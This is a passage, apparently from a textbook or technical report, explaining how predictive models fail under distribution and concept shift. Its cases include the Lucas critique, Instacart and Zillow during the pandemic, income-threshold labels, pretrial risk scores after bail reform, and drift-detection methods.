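where y is the state of the economy now, y′ its state in the next period, x the policy (tax rates, for example), ε random shocks, and θ the weights fitted to past data. To try out a new policy, economists kept θ and put in a different x. Lucas objects as follows:

1. The weights in θ summarise people's decisions, such as how much of a pay rise they spend.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect. A pay rise that will last justifies more spending than a one-off bonus.
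3. What they expect depends on the policy in force.
4. A new policy therefore changes θ as well as x, and a model that keeps the old θ gives wrong answers however well it fitted the past.

In one of his examples, households spend a fixed share of the steady income they expect in the long run, which they estimate from past years, giving recent ones the most weight. An economist can fit a formula that predicts their spending well from past incomes alone. Then the government announces a permanent extra 1,000 a year for everyone. With invented but plausible weights, people spend 900 more from the first year. The formula predicts 387 in the first year, 592 in the second and 715 in the third, because it treats the payment like any other rise in income, which might not last. If the government instead announces a single payment of 1,000, people spend only 45 more that year, but the formula again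 predicts 387 because the two payments look identical in the income data when they arrive.

Forecasts can be far off when they ignore how long people expect a policy to last. An earlier study of US tax credits for business investment treated each credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to expire hurry to buy equipment while it lasts. Lucas calculates that a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after five would stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as the earlier method implies, though he expects a somewhat smaller ratio if firms take longer to adjust.

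Models trained on past behaviour can still be useful for short-term forecasting, where Lucas considers his conclusion "of only occasional significance". He notes that forecasters were already refitting their equations often, ignoring data from before 1947, and shifting their predictions when recent errors all went the same way. These habits let forecasters follow slow changes in θ without explaining them. A supermarket can likewise predict next week's milk sales without knowing why people buy milk, as long as those reasons stay the same.

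Refitting a model can't help with a sudden change until data from the new conditions arrive. In Lucas's example, a temporary income-tax surcharge immediately changes the relation between income and spending. A good forecasting record under one policy is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of another.

### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart delivers groceries that its shoppers pick from ordinary stores. A model predicts whether each item will be on the shelf, so that the app can suggest replacements for items that are probably missing. The labels come from the shoppers, who mark items as found or not found.

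From mid-March 2020, customers stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. Instacart's main measure of its model fell from 93% to 61%, according to Vanian (2020) in the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. The engineers cut the training data from several weeks to ten days at most, recalculated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

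Worse predictions may not explain the whole drop. Vanian describes the measure both as the accuracy of the predictions and as a way to evaluate how many items shoppers find. If it is the share of promised items that were on the shelf, empty shelves would lower it even if the model still ranked items as well as before. Restocking would then raise it again, so the recovery doesn't show how much the ten-day window helped.

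Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports that orders had risen by 500% in a year. At six times the old rate, ten days bring in as many orders as 60 days did a year earlier. Instacart could therefore train a model on a shorter window of data with less harm to its predictions than a firm with steady sales could. Predictions would suffer mainly for rarely ordered items, which might have no orders in the past ten days.

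### Why Zillow stopped buying houses

Zillow, a US property website, also ran Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold houses. To make a profit, the business had to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow Group (2021) reported a third-quarter write-down of about $304 million, because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house bought, or 8% of the average price of the houses sold.

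Zillow told shareholders, in a letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, that it had aimed to keep its result per house within two percentage points either way. Instead, the result swung by about 12 points between the second quarter and the fourth, for which Zillow expected a loss of 5 to 7%. That implies a second-quarter gain of roughly the same size, so Zillow had first underestimated prices and then overestimated them.

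According to the letter, the causes were the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Tucker (2021) reports in *J. Tucker Testimony*, written for a congressional committee, that yearly growth in US home values rose from under 4% in February 2020 to over 13% in May 2021. A model that projects recent growth forward will underpredict prices while growth is speeding up and overpredict them once it slows. That would explain errors in both directions, but Zillow didn't say in its announcement which features failed.

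Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Later that month, other forecasters' predictions for US house prices over the following year ranged from a 16% rise (Goldman Sachs) to a 2.5% fall (the Mortgage Bankers Association), according to Fortune (2021).

But the company's own figures suggest that its business decisions also contributed to the losses. It bought more than three houses for every one it sold, and Zillow Group says it couldn't renovate and resell them fast enough. Each delay meant that a forecast had to stay accurate for longer. Most of the expected fourth-quarter losses were on houses Zillow had yet to buy, so by November it already knew that it would pay too much for them, presumably because it had agreed the prices earlier. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting,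 huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow also said the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would take too much capital.

The published totals aren't enough to show how much each cause contributed. That would require Zillow's forecast for each house on the day of the offer. The model was at fault if its forecasts were above the eventual sale prices, and the managers were at fault if they offered too much relative to the forecasts. Even this comparison can mislead, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. A model that is right on average across all houses can therefore still overvalue the ones the company buys.

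### Inflation forecasts based on calm decades

Forecasters also underestimated the general rise in prices. US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93% in 2021, while forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89% (Stevanović, 2026, *Who Saw It Coming?*). Stevanović tests a simple model that predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's inflation and forecast error. Fitted to all the data up to December 2020, the model predicted about 3.5% for 2021.

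The same model did much better when Stevanović fitted it only to 1973–1980, a period of oil shocks and high inflation. In another version, he kept the full data but added the model's errors from 1978 and 1979, which brought the forecast to 6.83%. He concludes that the original model failed mainly because decades of stable prices had dominated the data and set its weights, not because of its form.

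Instacart's engineers improved their model by discarding older data, whereas this model needed data from more than 40 years earlier. But it is far easier to pick the right decade in hindsight. Stevanović argues that forecasters could have seen the resemblance to that earlier period by December 2020, when commodity prices were rising and supply chains were under record pressure. A harder test would be to apply the same rule to every earlier year with similar warning signs and count the false alarms.

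In February 2021, before the large price rises, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, compared with 3.0% among those under 40. The older group seem to have had past inflation in mind. In terms of the Lucas critique, two shoppers can respond differently to the same price rise because they have lived through different policies.

### A label fixed at 50,000 dollars

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACSIncome, a task for testing prediction methods on American Community Survey data. A model uses ten features, such as age, occupation and hours worked, to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. None of the features is an amount of money, but the label depends on the $50,000 threshold.

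Suppose a model predicts whether workers earn more than 50,000, and then all wages and prices rise by 25%. Someone who earned 42,000 now earns 52,500 and crosses the threshold, although their pay buys the same amount as before. In the old money, the threshold has dropped to 50,000 / 1.25 = 40,000. If 320 of 1,000 workers earned more than 50,000 before the rise and another 130 earned between 40,000 and 50,000, the share above the threshold goes from 32% to 45%. A model that classified everyone correctly before would now get those 130 people wrong.

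This is concept shift, because people with the same age, job and hours now have a different chance of being above the line. It isn't pure label shift, because the 130 people newly above the line tend to have lower-paid jobs than those who were already above it. If the model's scores still rank people by likely income, moving its cut-off or recalibrating it will correct most of the error.

The $50,000 threshold comes from UCI Adult, a dataset based on a 1994 survey, in which about 24% of people earned more than that amount. In the 2018 ACSIncome data, the figure is 37%, though the two surveys select people differently. Ding and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 data and tested it on data from each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, while the gap between the shares of White and Black people it predicted would earn more than $50,000 barely changed.

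That is a mild test of inflation, because US consumer prices rose by only about 6% between 2014 and 2018. By 2018, the line was worth roughly $47,000 in 2014 money. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the line's falling real value from other changes in the labour market. Since the survey records actual incomes, researchers could relabel the 2018 data with a line of about $53,000 and see how much of the loss disappears.

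Using a model in another state seems to matter more than using it four years later. *Explanation Shift* (2023) took a model trained on 2014 data from California and compared how it used its features on 2018 data from several states. The change was smallest in California. But this method uses only the features and how the model uses them, so it can't detect a change in what the label means.

Retraining a model every year keeps it up to date with the income threshold, but its accuracy still can't be compared across years. Ding and colleagues report 86.4% accuracy for a model trained and tested on 1994 data and 80.8% for one trained and tested on 2018 data. The 1994 task looks easier mainly because always answering "below" would be right about 76% of the time in 1994, compared with 63% in 2018. The 2018 model beats that constant answer by about 18 percentage points, and the 1994 model beats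 it by about 10.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) finds that the difference between men and women in the Californian data had grown by 2019. The falling income line could explain some of that growth, because it reaches the middle of the men's incomes, where many of them are concentrated, before it reaches the middle of the women's.

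### Deflating, ranking and taking ratios

The most direct repair is to *deflate* amounts, which means dividing them by a price index so that every year is in the same money. This works if all wages and prices rise together. If prices rise by 25% but wages by only 10%, the right adjustment to an income threshold of 50,000 depends on what the label is meant to measure. To represent the same purchasing power, the threshold should move to 62,500, and fewer people will reach it because they are poorer. It should move to 55,000 if it is meant to represent the same position among earners.

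Deflating also fails when relative prices move. Suppose food prices rise by 10% while prices overall rise by 25%. A family that spent 500 a month on food now pays 550 for the same groceries. Dividing by the general index gives 440 at the old prices, so the family appears to have cut its food spending by 12%. A food price index would give the correct 500, but a model that uses many kinds of spending would need a separate index for each.

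Correcting for inflation sometimes makes no difference. *TabLLM* (2022) tested a language model on the 1994 income data without training it on them. Multiplying the dollar amounts by 1.79 to bring them up to 2021 prices left the score unchanged at 0.80. Perhaps the model relied on people's jobs and education and made little use of exact amounts.

Labels based on rank, such as "in the top quarter of earners", don't need an index because they don't change when everyone's pay rises by the same percentage. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) sets its income threshold at the median, $56,000, but a median has this advantage only if someone recalculates it each year. Ranks also hide any change that affects everyone equally, such as a recession that halves all incomes.

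A person's rank can also change while their income stays the same. ACSIncome includes only people who have worked in the past year. Suppose 760 of 1,000 workers earn less than a nurse, and the 200 lowest-paid then lose their jobs and drop out of the data. The nurse now earns more than 560 of 800 workers, so her position falls from the 76th percentile to the 70th on the same salary.

Cai and Ye's method, which rescales each feature according to the date, learns its own correction:

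new x = γ(t) · g(x, λ(t)) + β(t)

Here g is a function that makes a lopsided distribution more symmetric, λ sets the shape of g, γ changes the spread and β changes the average. λ, γ and β all depend on the date t. This suits steady inflation, because the model can learn the trend from past years and project it forward. A sudden burst of inflation after training ends is harder to handle, because the date alone doesn't indicate that prices have jumped.

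*Ratios* cancel inflation when both amounts rise by the same percentage. A tenant who earns 50,000 and pays 15,000 in rent spends 30% of income on it, and still does if both rise by a quarter. If rents rise by 40% and wages by 10%, the ratio becomes 38%. The tenant is worse off, and the model's input should reflect this. But if 38% used to be rare and is now normal, a cut-off of 35% that once picked out a few struggling tenants will flag most tenants.

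### When the same discount means two things

Shops often also use the ratio of the current price to the regular price. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) shows why this may not be enough. In its simulation, a temporary price cut raises sales by about 2.5% for each 1% off (an elasticity of −2.5), while a change in the regular price has an elasticity of only −0.5. The study bases this difference on research into real promotions. One likely reason is that shoppers stock up during a sale because they expect the price to go back up, much as firms hurry to use a temporary tax credit.

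If a tariff raises a product's regular price by 10% and the elasticity is −0.5, sales fall by about 5%. A model that had learned an elasticity of −2.5 from promotions would predict a fall of 21%, and the shop would order far too little. A model whose only price feature was the ratio of the current price to the regular price might predict no fall, because that ratio returns to 1 once the new price counts as regular.

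*Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026) by default treats the highest price of the past 12 weeks as the regular price. A lasting price rise therefore counts as the new regular price immediately, but a lasting cut looks like a promotion for about 12 weeks. To avoid this, the paper also gives the models the retailer's own record of its regular prices. One of its designs uses two models. The first forecasts sales at the current regular price with no promotion planned, and the second, a simple regression, estimates how much a planned price would change those sales. This is close to Lucas's distinction between forecasting under the current policy and predicting the effect of a new one.

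A model that knows the regular price can still mispredict sales if a competitor changes how much a discount increases them. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives an invented example in which a 20% discount multiplies sales by 2.5 until a new rival starts running frequent promotions, and by 1.6 afterwards. If one week in four has a promotion and total sales stay the same, a shop that used to sell 100 units in an ordinary week and 250 in a promotion week now sells about 120 and 191. The old model still predicts the four-week total correctly, but it overestimates sales by 59 units in each promotion week and underestimates them by 20 in each ordinary week. The shop would notice only if it checked the errors for the two kinds of week separately.

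## Pretrial risk scores after bail reform

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts have traditionally relied on money bail, a deposit that defendants lose if they don't turn up. Some states now rely instead on scores that predict how a defendant will behave if released, and courts have also begun to help people keep their court dates. Bail reform can change how often people miss court, whereas the credit-reporting law of 2020 changed how lenders recorded missed payments. Lucas described this problem, in which a policy alters the behaviour a model has learned.

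### How the Public Safety Assessment works

A pretrial risk score usually predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date and whether they will be charged with a new crime before the case ends. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The PSA's published formula adds up points for a defendant's age and record.

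| Factor | Points, missed court | Points, new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (once), 4 (more often) | 1 (once), 2 (more often) |
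| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 |

The formula then converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed court date gets four points for risk of missing court, which gives a score of 4. A second recent missed date would raise the score to 5. A separate flag marks a higher risk of violent crime and is based partly on whether the current charge is violent.

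The scores are not probabilities. Each court has its own grid that turns the two scores into recommended release conditions, ranging from no supervision to close monitoring. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, the grid used to recommend detention or release with maximum conditions for the highest scores. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that the courts removed the word "detain" in 2023 because the tool was meant only to guide conditions after a judge had decided on release.

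### The argument about "zombie predictions"

Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue in *Danger Ahead* that reform makes such scores out of date:

1. Developers fit a score to defendants from before the reform, when many got no reminders or other help.
2. The reform adds reminders and support, so people with the same record miss court less often.
3. The score still reflects the old risk.
4. Judges who rely on it detain or supervise people whose current risk doesn't justify it.

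They call the results "zombie predictions".

Good experimental evidence supports the second step. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), studied people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence, such as trespassing in a park. A redesigned summons form moved the court date from near the bottom to the top, and the warning about arrest warrants from the back to the front.

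Police officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016, mostly as their old pads ran out. The researchers compared summonses issued just before and after each officer's switch, a method called regression discontinuity. The share of people who missed court fell from 47% to 40.8%.

In a second study, they randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given a phone number to receive no texts or three texts in the week before their court date. Of those who got no texts, 37.9% missed court, compared with 29.9% of those who got them. Texts that both warned people about the consequences of missing court and prompted them to plan the trip worked best, cutting the rate by 9.9 percentage points.

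Many people evidently miss court because they overlook or forget the date. The size of the effect may not carry over to the PSA, though, because courts don't usually detain people or require bail for these minor offences, and only about 11% of people gave a phone number.

### When the ranking survives but the risk is too high

In this invented example, a model's predictions are exactly right until a reform cuts everyone's risk of missing court by 30%. That is roughly the reduction the New York form and texts would achieve together if their effects multiplied.

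| Risk group | People | Miss court before reform | Miss court after reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10% | 7% |
| Medium | 300 | 30% | 21% |
| High | 200 | 50% | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 24% | 16.8% |
| AUROC | | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The model ranks people almost as well as before. But if the court detains everyone with a predicted risk of at least 40%, it still detains all 200 people in the high group, even though their true risk is now 35% and the court should detain nobody under its own rule.

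Detention also hides the error, because people in jail can't show that they would have come to court. The court could still see that only 98 people in the other two groups missed a date, instead of the predicted 140. To correct the prediction for the high group, it would have to assume that the reform helped that group as much as the other two.

The PSA gives no percentages, so the equivalent error would arise in the grid if officials chose the conditions for each score with older failure rates in mind. Part of the error should correct itself, because people who miss fewer court dates get fewer points in later cases. But a date missed more than two years ago still adds a point, even if a badly designed form was the reason.

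### What happened in New Jersey

In January 2017, New Jersey switched from a system that relied heavily on money bail to one based on the PSA, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. New Jersey Courts reported that judges ordered bail for only 102 of 44,383 defendants in 2018.

The ACLU of New Jersey, summarising the courts' report for 2018, says that rates of missed court appearances and new crime were "not meaningfully different" from those under money bail. These rates should have fallen if the reform had made defendants much more reliable, so the finding is evidence against Koepke and Robinson. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reform also changed who was released. In October 2018, 6,000 fewer people were in jail awaiting trial than six years earlier. If the people released were riskier on average, an unchanged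 failure rate could mean that the risk for any given kind of person fell. A proper test would compare people with the same score before and after 2017.

Later changes pushed the two outcomes in different directions. Court appearance rose from about 90% before the pandemic to over 97% in 2020, which New Jersey Courts attribute partly to hearings by phone and video. The rate of missed court dates therefore fell by more than two thirds, the kind of change Koepke and Robinson had in mind. That rate has since risen, but appearance has stayed above 90%.

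The share of released defendants charged with another indictable offence, the state's term for more serious crimes, rose from under 14% in 2017–2019 to 20.7% in 2021, then fell to 17.6% in 2023. Slower courts are one reason, because people who wait longer for trial have more time to be charged again. About 78% of defendants arrested in 2017 had their cases resolved by the end of the following October, compared with 47% of those arrested in 2023. The state also expunged many minor cases, which removed lower-risk people from the data. A prediction based on the early years would therefore have underestimated new crime.

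### Failure rates for the same score

New Jersey's report gives no AUROC, but studies in New Mexico do. For cases from 2017 to early 2020 in Bernalillo County, the AUROC was 0.64 for both missed court and new crime, and 0.57 for violent crime. Severson and Ferguson extended the data to June 2023 and found similar AUROCs, between 0.58 and 0.69. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested the PSA in two other judicial districts and found AUROCs of 0.713 for missed court, 0.678 for new crime and 0.584 for violent crime. The table shows the share of people with each score who failed, with Bernalillo's rates calculated from the counts in the 2024 study.

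| Score | Missed court, Bernalillo | Missed court, two districts | New crime, Bernalillo | New crime, two districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 16.8% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 27.2% | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 30.4% | 36.7% | 23.4% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 37.6% | 50.0% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 45.3% | 51.5% | 30.2% | 40.4% |

In New Jersey, 66.2% of people arrested in 2023 with a new-crime score of 6 were charged again, more than twice the share in Bernalillo. The two figures cover different offences and defendants, but the length of the pretrial period probably matters too. It averaged 337 days in New Jersey, while half the people in the Bernalillo study were free for 50 days or less. A score of 6 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of a new charge, even if it marks the riskiest group everywhere.

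Bernalillo's rate of missed court also changed, rising from 19.7% for cases opened before the pandemic to 29.7% during it and 33.5% afterwards. Severson and Ferguson mainly blame a state Supreme Court order of March 2022, which gave defendants who were not in custody more chances to miss court by requiring extra status hearings for them. The county had 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023.

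The explanation is plausible, but the middle period began two years before the order, and the last covers only cases opened in the final eight weeks of the data. Still, the scores ranked defendants about as well as before, while the failure rate rose by half or more. Unlike the reform in the invented example, this one makes old predictions too low.

### Whether courts check and update their scores

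The usual reply to Koepke and Robinson is that courts can test a score regularly and update it. Severson and Ferguson cite a professional association's advice to revalidate every two to three years. California's SB 36 requires validation of pretrial tools, as Sonoma County (2023) explains in a report on its own tool.

Some places check their risk scores regularly. New Jersey does so every year, and Bernalillo County published studies in 2021 and 2024. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), funded by the MacArthur Foundation, covers 4,570 cases in South Dakota.

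Poor jail records limited how many cases Severson and colleagues could study in New Mexico. They had data from six districts but trusted the jail records of only two, which left them with 10,872 of 53,268 cases. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the remaining logs were handwritten or badly scanned. By December 2025, 12 of the state's 13 districts were using the PSA.

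Validation also tends to check whether people with higher scores fail more often, which doesn't show whether a model is out of date. *The Public Safety Assessment* (Center for Effective Public Policy, 2021) calls the tool valid in four states because people with higher scores succeed less often. New Jersey Courts likewise conclude that it works as intended because failure rates rise with the score. The outdated model in the invented example would pass this test too, since 7%, 21% and 35% are still in the right order. To find and correct the error, a court would have to compare current failure rates with those it assumed when it set the conditions, then move its cut-offs. When Bernalillo revised its grid in April 2023, it changed the colours and wording but kept the same supervision levels.

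Updating a risk score can also make it worse. Severson and Ferguson found almost no correlation between the age factor and new crime (−0.016), and suggest that the county may need to rescore it. But young people have had less time to build up a record, which could hide an effect of age. Among defendants with no pending charge, conviction or missed court date, only age separates a new-crime score of 1 from a score of 2. In that group, 10.9% of those aged 22 or younger were charged again, compared with 8.3% of older people. Age still seems to help predict new charges once the defendant's record is taken into account, so dropping it because of the overall correlation would probably be a mistake.

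### When a rule redefines the label

Bernalillo's extra hearings changed what "missed court" covers. Officials sometimes change a label more directly by rewriting its definition. They then know exactly what has changed, without waiting for it to show up in a model's errors.

Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, uses this knowledge to find the old labels that have become wrong. Suppose a bank's rule marks payments above 5,000 as suspicious, and the bank lowers the limit to 3,000. Only payments between the two limits need a new label. In general, if Q is the old rule, Q′ the new one and z a past case, the affected cases are those where

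Q(z) ≠ Q′(z)

For complicated rules, the method first sets aside cases whose label can't have changed. If a rule requires two conditions and only one has changed, a case that fails the unchanged condition is still labelled "no". The method applies the new rule only to the remaining cases.

The Bernalillo figures show how this could work for a court. Suppose the county counts only new felony charges as failures, instead of all new charges. The 18,080 people with no new charge keep their labels, so only the other 4,307 need checking. For 1,671 of them, the most serious new charge was a misdemeanour or petty misdemeanour, so their label changes to "no". Without any change in behaviour, the overall failure rate falls from 19.2% to 11.8%, and the rate for people with a score of 6 falls from 30.2% to 18.1%.

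Some definitions need human judgement. If a court decided to count only deliberate absences, its records might not show who had simply forgotten. Lamaakal's method asks people to label a sample of such cases, chosen because they are uncertain and typical of the rest. It then updates the model by minimising

total error = L_repair + λ L_stable

where L_repair is the error on the relabelled cases, L_stable the error on a sample of cases whose labels haven't changed, and λ sets how much weight the second group gets.

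In Lamaakal's tests, the updated models were 92.3% accurate. The method reprocessed 14.7% of the old records and took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. The tests used financial, demographic, cybersecurity and network data, not court records. A county with 22,000 cases and a simple rule could relabel them all quickly, so the time saved matters mainly for large archives or rules that are slow to apply.

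Relabelling works only if the records contain the information needed to apply the new rule. Bernalillo could remove missed status hearings from its recent labels, but it can't add them to cases from 2018, because nobody knows who would have missed a hearing that the court never scheduled. In New Jersey, expungement removes the whole case from the courts' systems, so researchers can't apply a new definition to it later.

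Relabelling also would not correct for reminders like those in New York, because the labels for people who missed court before the new form are still right. Only new cases can show how often similar people miss court now.

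## Finding drifted features and choosing which data to train on

A court that rewrites a definition knows which of its old labels have become wrong, but most people who run a model know less. They may see only that accuracy has dropped or that daily life has changed, and they have to work out which features have stopped helping and which old data are still worth using. The easiest checks need only the features.

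### Has the feature's distribution moved?

Lenders mostly use the *population stability index* (PSI). Sort a feature's values into categories, and let p be a category's share of the training data and p′ its share of recent data. Then

PSI = Σ (p′ − p) ln(p′ / p)

In the invented lockdown example, the share of students at home rises from 36% to 92%, and the share who go out falls from 64% to 8%:

PSI = 0.56 × ln(0.92 / 0.36) − 0.56 × ln(0.08 / 0.64) = 0.53 + 1.16 = 1.69

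*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb, from Lewis, that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The lockdown figure is nearly seven times the 0.25 threshold.

But a high PSI shows only that P(X) has moved, and a model can be inaccurate even when the PSI is low. In the label-shift version of the example, depression rises from 40% to 55%, but the share at home rises only from 36% to 42%. The PSI is 0.015, although the model's average prediction is 12 points too low. In GLOBEM, the relationship between morning phone use and depression could have reversed with a PSI of zero if students had used their phones in the morning as much as before.

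The fixed thresholds also ignore sample size. The review cites Yurdakul and Naranjo, who worked out how much the index varies by chance. With ten categories, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 when each period has 100 cases, and about 0.002 when each has 10,000. Real shifts can also fall below a threshold. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift with a PSI of about 0.25, and 27.5% of the samples came out below 0.25. The index is infinite if a category is empty in only one period, which would have happened with the Boston hospital's new heart-rate code even though the patients' hearts had not changed.

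PSI measures one feature at a time, so it misses changes in how features relate to each other. In GLOBEM, for example, steps and distance stopped rising and falling together. A classifier trained to distinguish old cases from recent ones can catch such changes, and Xu and colleagues used this method on the four years of GLOBEM.

### Has the relation to the outcome changed?

Comparing P(Y|X) requires recent labels, but sometimes a small number is enough. Suppose the university in the example surveys 100 students during lockdown. About 92 are at home, and 38 of those are depressed. That rate is 41%, give or take ten points, which is clearly below the 67% the model predicts. The other eight students are too few to show whether the risk has changed among those who go out.

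With dozens of features, it is harder to know where to look. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, an earlier version of their study of five tabular datasets, propose this procedure:

1. Train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones.
2. Use it to give the most weight to kinds of cases that are common in both sets.
3. With those weights, fit one model to the old labels and another to the new ones.
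4. Fit a small decision tree to the size of the disagreement between the two models. Its branches describe the people for whom the relation has changed.

In a test across places rather than over time, a model trained in California to predict who earns over $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Changes in P(Y|X), the relationship between the features and income, accounted for 89% of the loss. The tree picked out college-educated people working full-time in fields such as management, finance and law. Adding a column for how well people speak English cut the loss to 2.1 points. This worked because Californians differ in how well they speak English, so the model could learn how that relates to income. It could not have learned the effect of lockdowns from 2019 data, because a "lockdown" column would have had the same value in every row.

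It is unclear how often P(Y|X) changes over time. Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of datasets in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, and in 80% of them they attribute the fall mainly to changes in P(Y|X). But these pairs mostly compare places. In the one comparison over time that they show in detail, from 2010 to 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and changes in P(Y|X) accounted for only 13% of that. Cai and Ye, however, state that shifts over time in tabular data are mostly concept shifts, meaning changes in P(Y|X). One pair of years is too little evidence to resolve this disagreement, so a team should measure how much of the fall in accuracy on its own data comes from changes in P(Y|X).

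### What to do while labels are late

A bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and two years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds of signal that a team can watch in the meantime.

| Signal | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | At once | Misses changes in what a score means |
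| Distribution of the features | At once | Misses changes in what a feature means |
| The model's uncertainty | At once | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between several models | At once | Misses errors they all share |
| Manual reviews, complaints, overruled decisions | Days to weeks | Staffing and policy affect these too |
| Labels that arrive early | Days to weeks | Early cases may be untypical |
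| Approximate labels from rules or other data | At once | Their errors build up |

Early labels can be unreliable just when lenders most need them. Under the CARES Act, many missed payments in 2020 never appeared in credit files, so a forecast based on early missed payments would have been too optimistic.

Solozobov tested the first three signals in the table on 590,540 online payments, training a simple model on the first month and adding artificial changes to the next five. The signals detected added noise in the features in all five months, whether or not the labels changed too. When Solozobov relabelled more and more fraud as legitimate and left the features alone, the signals detected nothing, which was certain in advance because none of them uses labels. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.162 to 0.008. In the first month of added noise, the signals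 raised an alarm although the F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. The alarms were therefore not a reliable sign of whether the model had got worse.

Estimating accuracy from the model's own probabilities has the same gap. During lockdown, the old model gives each of the 920 students at home a 67% chance of being depressed, and each of the other 80 a 75% chance of not being depressed. If those probabilities were right, the model's accuracy would be 67%, but it is actually 44%. The estimate includes the 4.7-point loss from covariate shift but not the 23.3-point loss from concept shift.

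Solozobov proposes checking true outcomes at regular intervals and, when the signals disagree, quickly labelling a sample of recent cases. In the example, 100 such labels would put accuracy between about 34% and 54%, far enough below 67% to reveal the problem.

### Which mechanism changed?

Two shifts can look alike in the data and still need different repairs. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by its cause. They picture the data as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which every variable follows a rule

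X_i = f_i(causes of X_i, U_i)

where U_i stands for chance and everything outside the diagram. Drift is a change in one of the pieces.

| Type of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | How often the values of a starting variable occur | A hotter summer raises electricity demand |
| Endogenous | How one feature responds to its causes | An app keeps students signed in, so the same study produces fewer logins |
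| Target | How the outcome responds to its causes | A new tariff changes how much demand rises with heat |
| Confounder | A variable that affects both a feature and the outcome | Patients are sicker, so more get a drug and fewer recover |
| Structural | An arrow appears or disappears | A new tax starts to affect demand |

The lockdown example fits two of these types, because the type depends partly on which variables the analyst includes in the diagram. Depression makes students stay home, and lockdown changed the strength of that effect, which is endogenous drift. If the analyst adds the stay-at-home order as a variable, the diagram gains a new arrow from the order to staying home, which is structural drift.

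Barboza and colleagues simulated each type of drift and measured how far the features moved, how far the fitted relation to the outcome moved, and how much accuracy a decision tree lost. Target drift could be told apart because the features did not move. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all moved both the features and the fitted relation, so those measurements can't separate them. Barboza and colleagues accept that observed data alone may not identify the cause, especially when a confounder is unmeasured. Dated events, such as the hospital's software change in 2008, and experiments, such as the randomised text messages in New York, are better evidence of the cause.

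In the simulation, when the features included *effects* of the outcome, the tree relied on them and predicted well even while the outcome's causes were changing. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the outcome stopped causing one of these effects. This bears directly on phone sensing, because staying home, short sleep and unlocking a phone at night may all be effects of depression, and a lockdown can abruptly weaken such a link.

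### What drift detectors can and cannot detect

A *drift detector* is a program that watches a stream of cases and raises an alarm when something changes. Khan and Sadaoui divide detectors into those that monitor the model's errors, which need labels, and those that compare feature distributions, which don't but give more false alarms. EDDM, an error-based detector, tracks the number of cases between one error and the next. If m is the average gap and s its standard deviation, it calculates

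(m + 2s) / (highest value of m + 2s so far)

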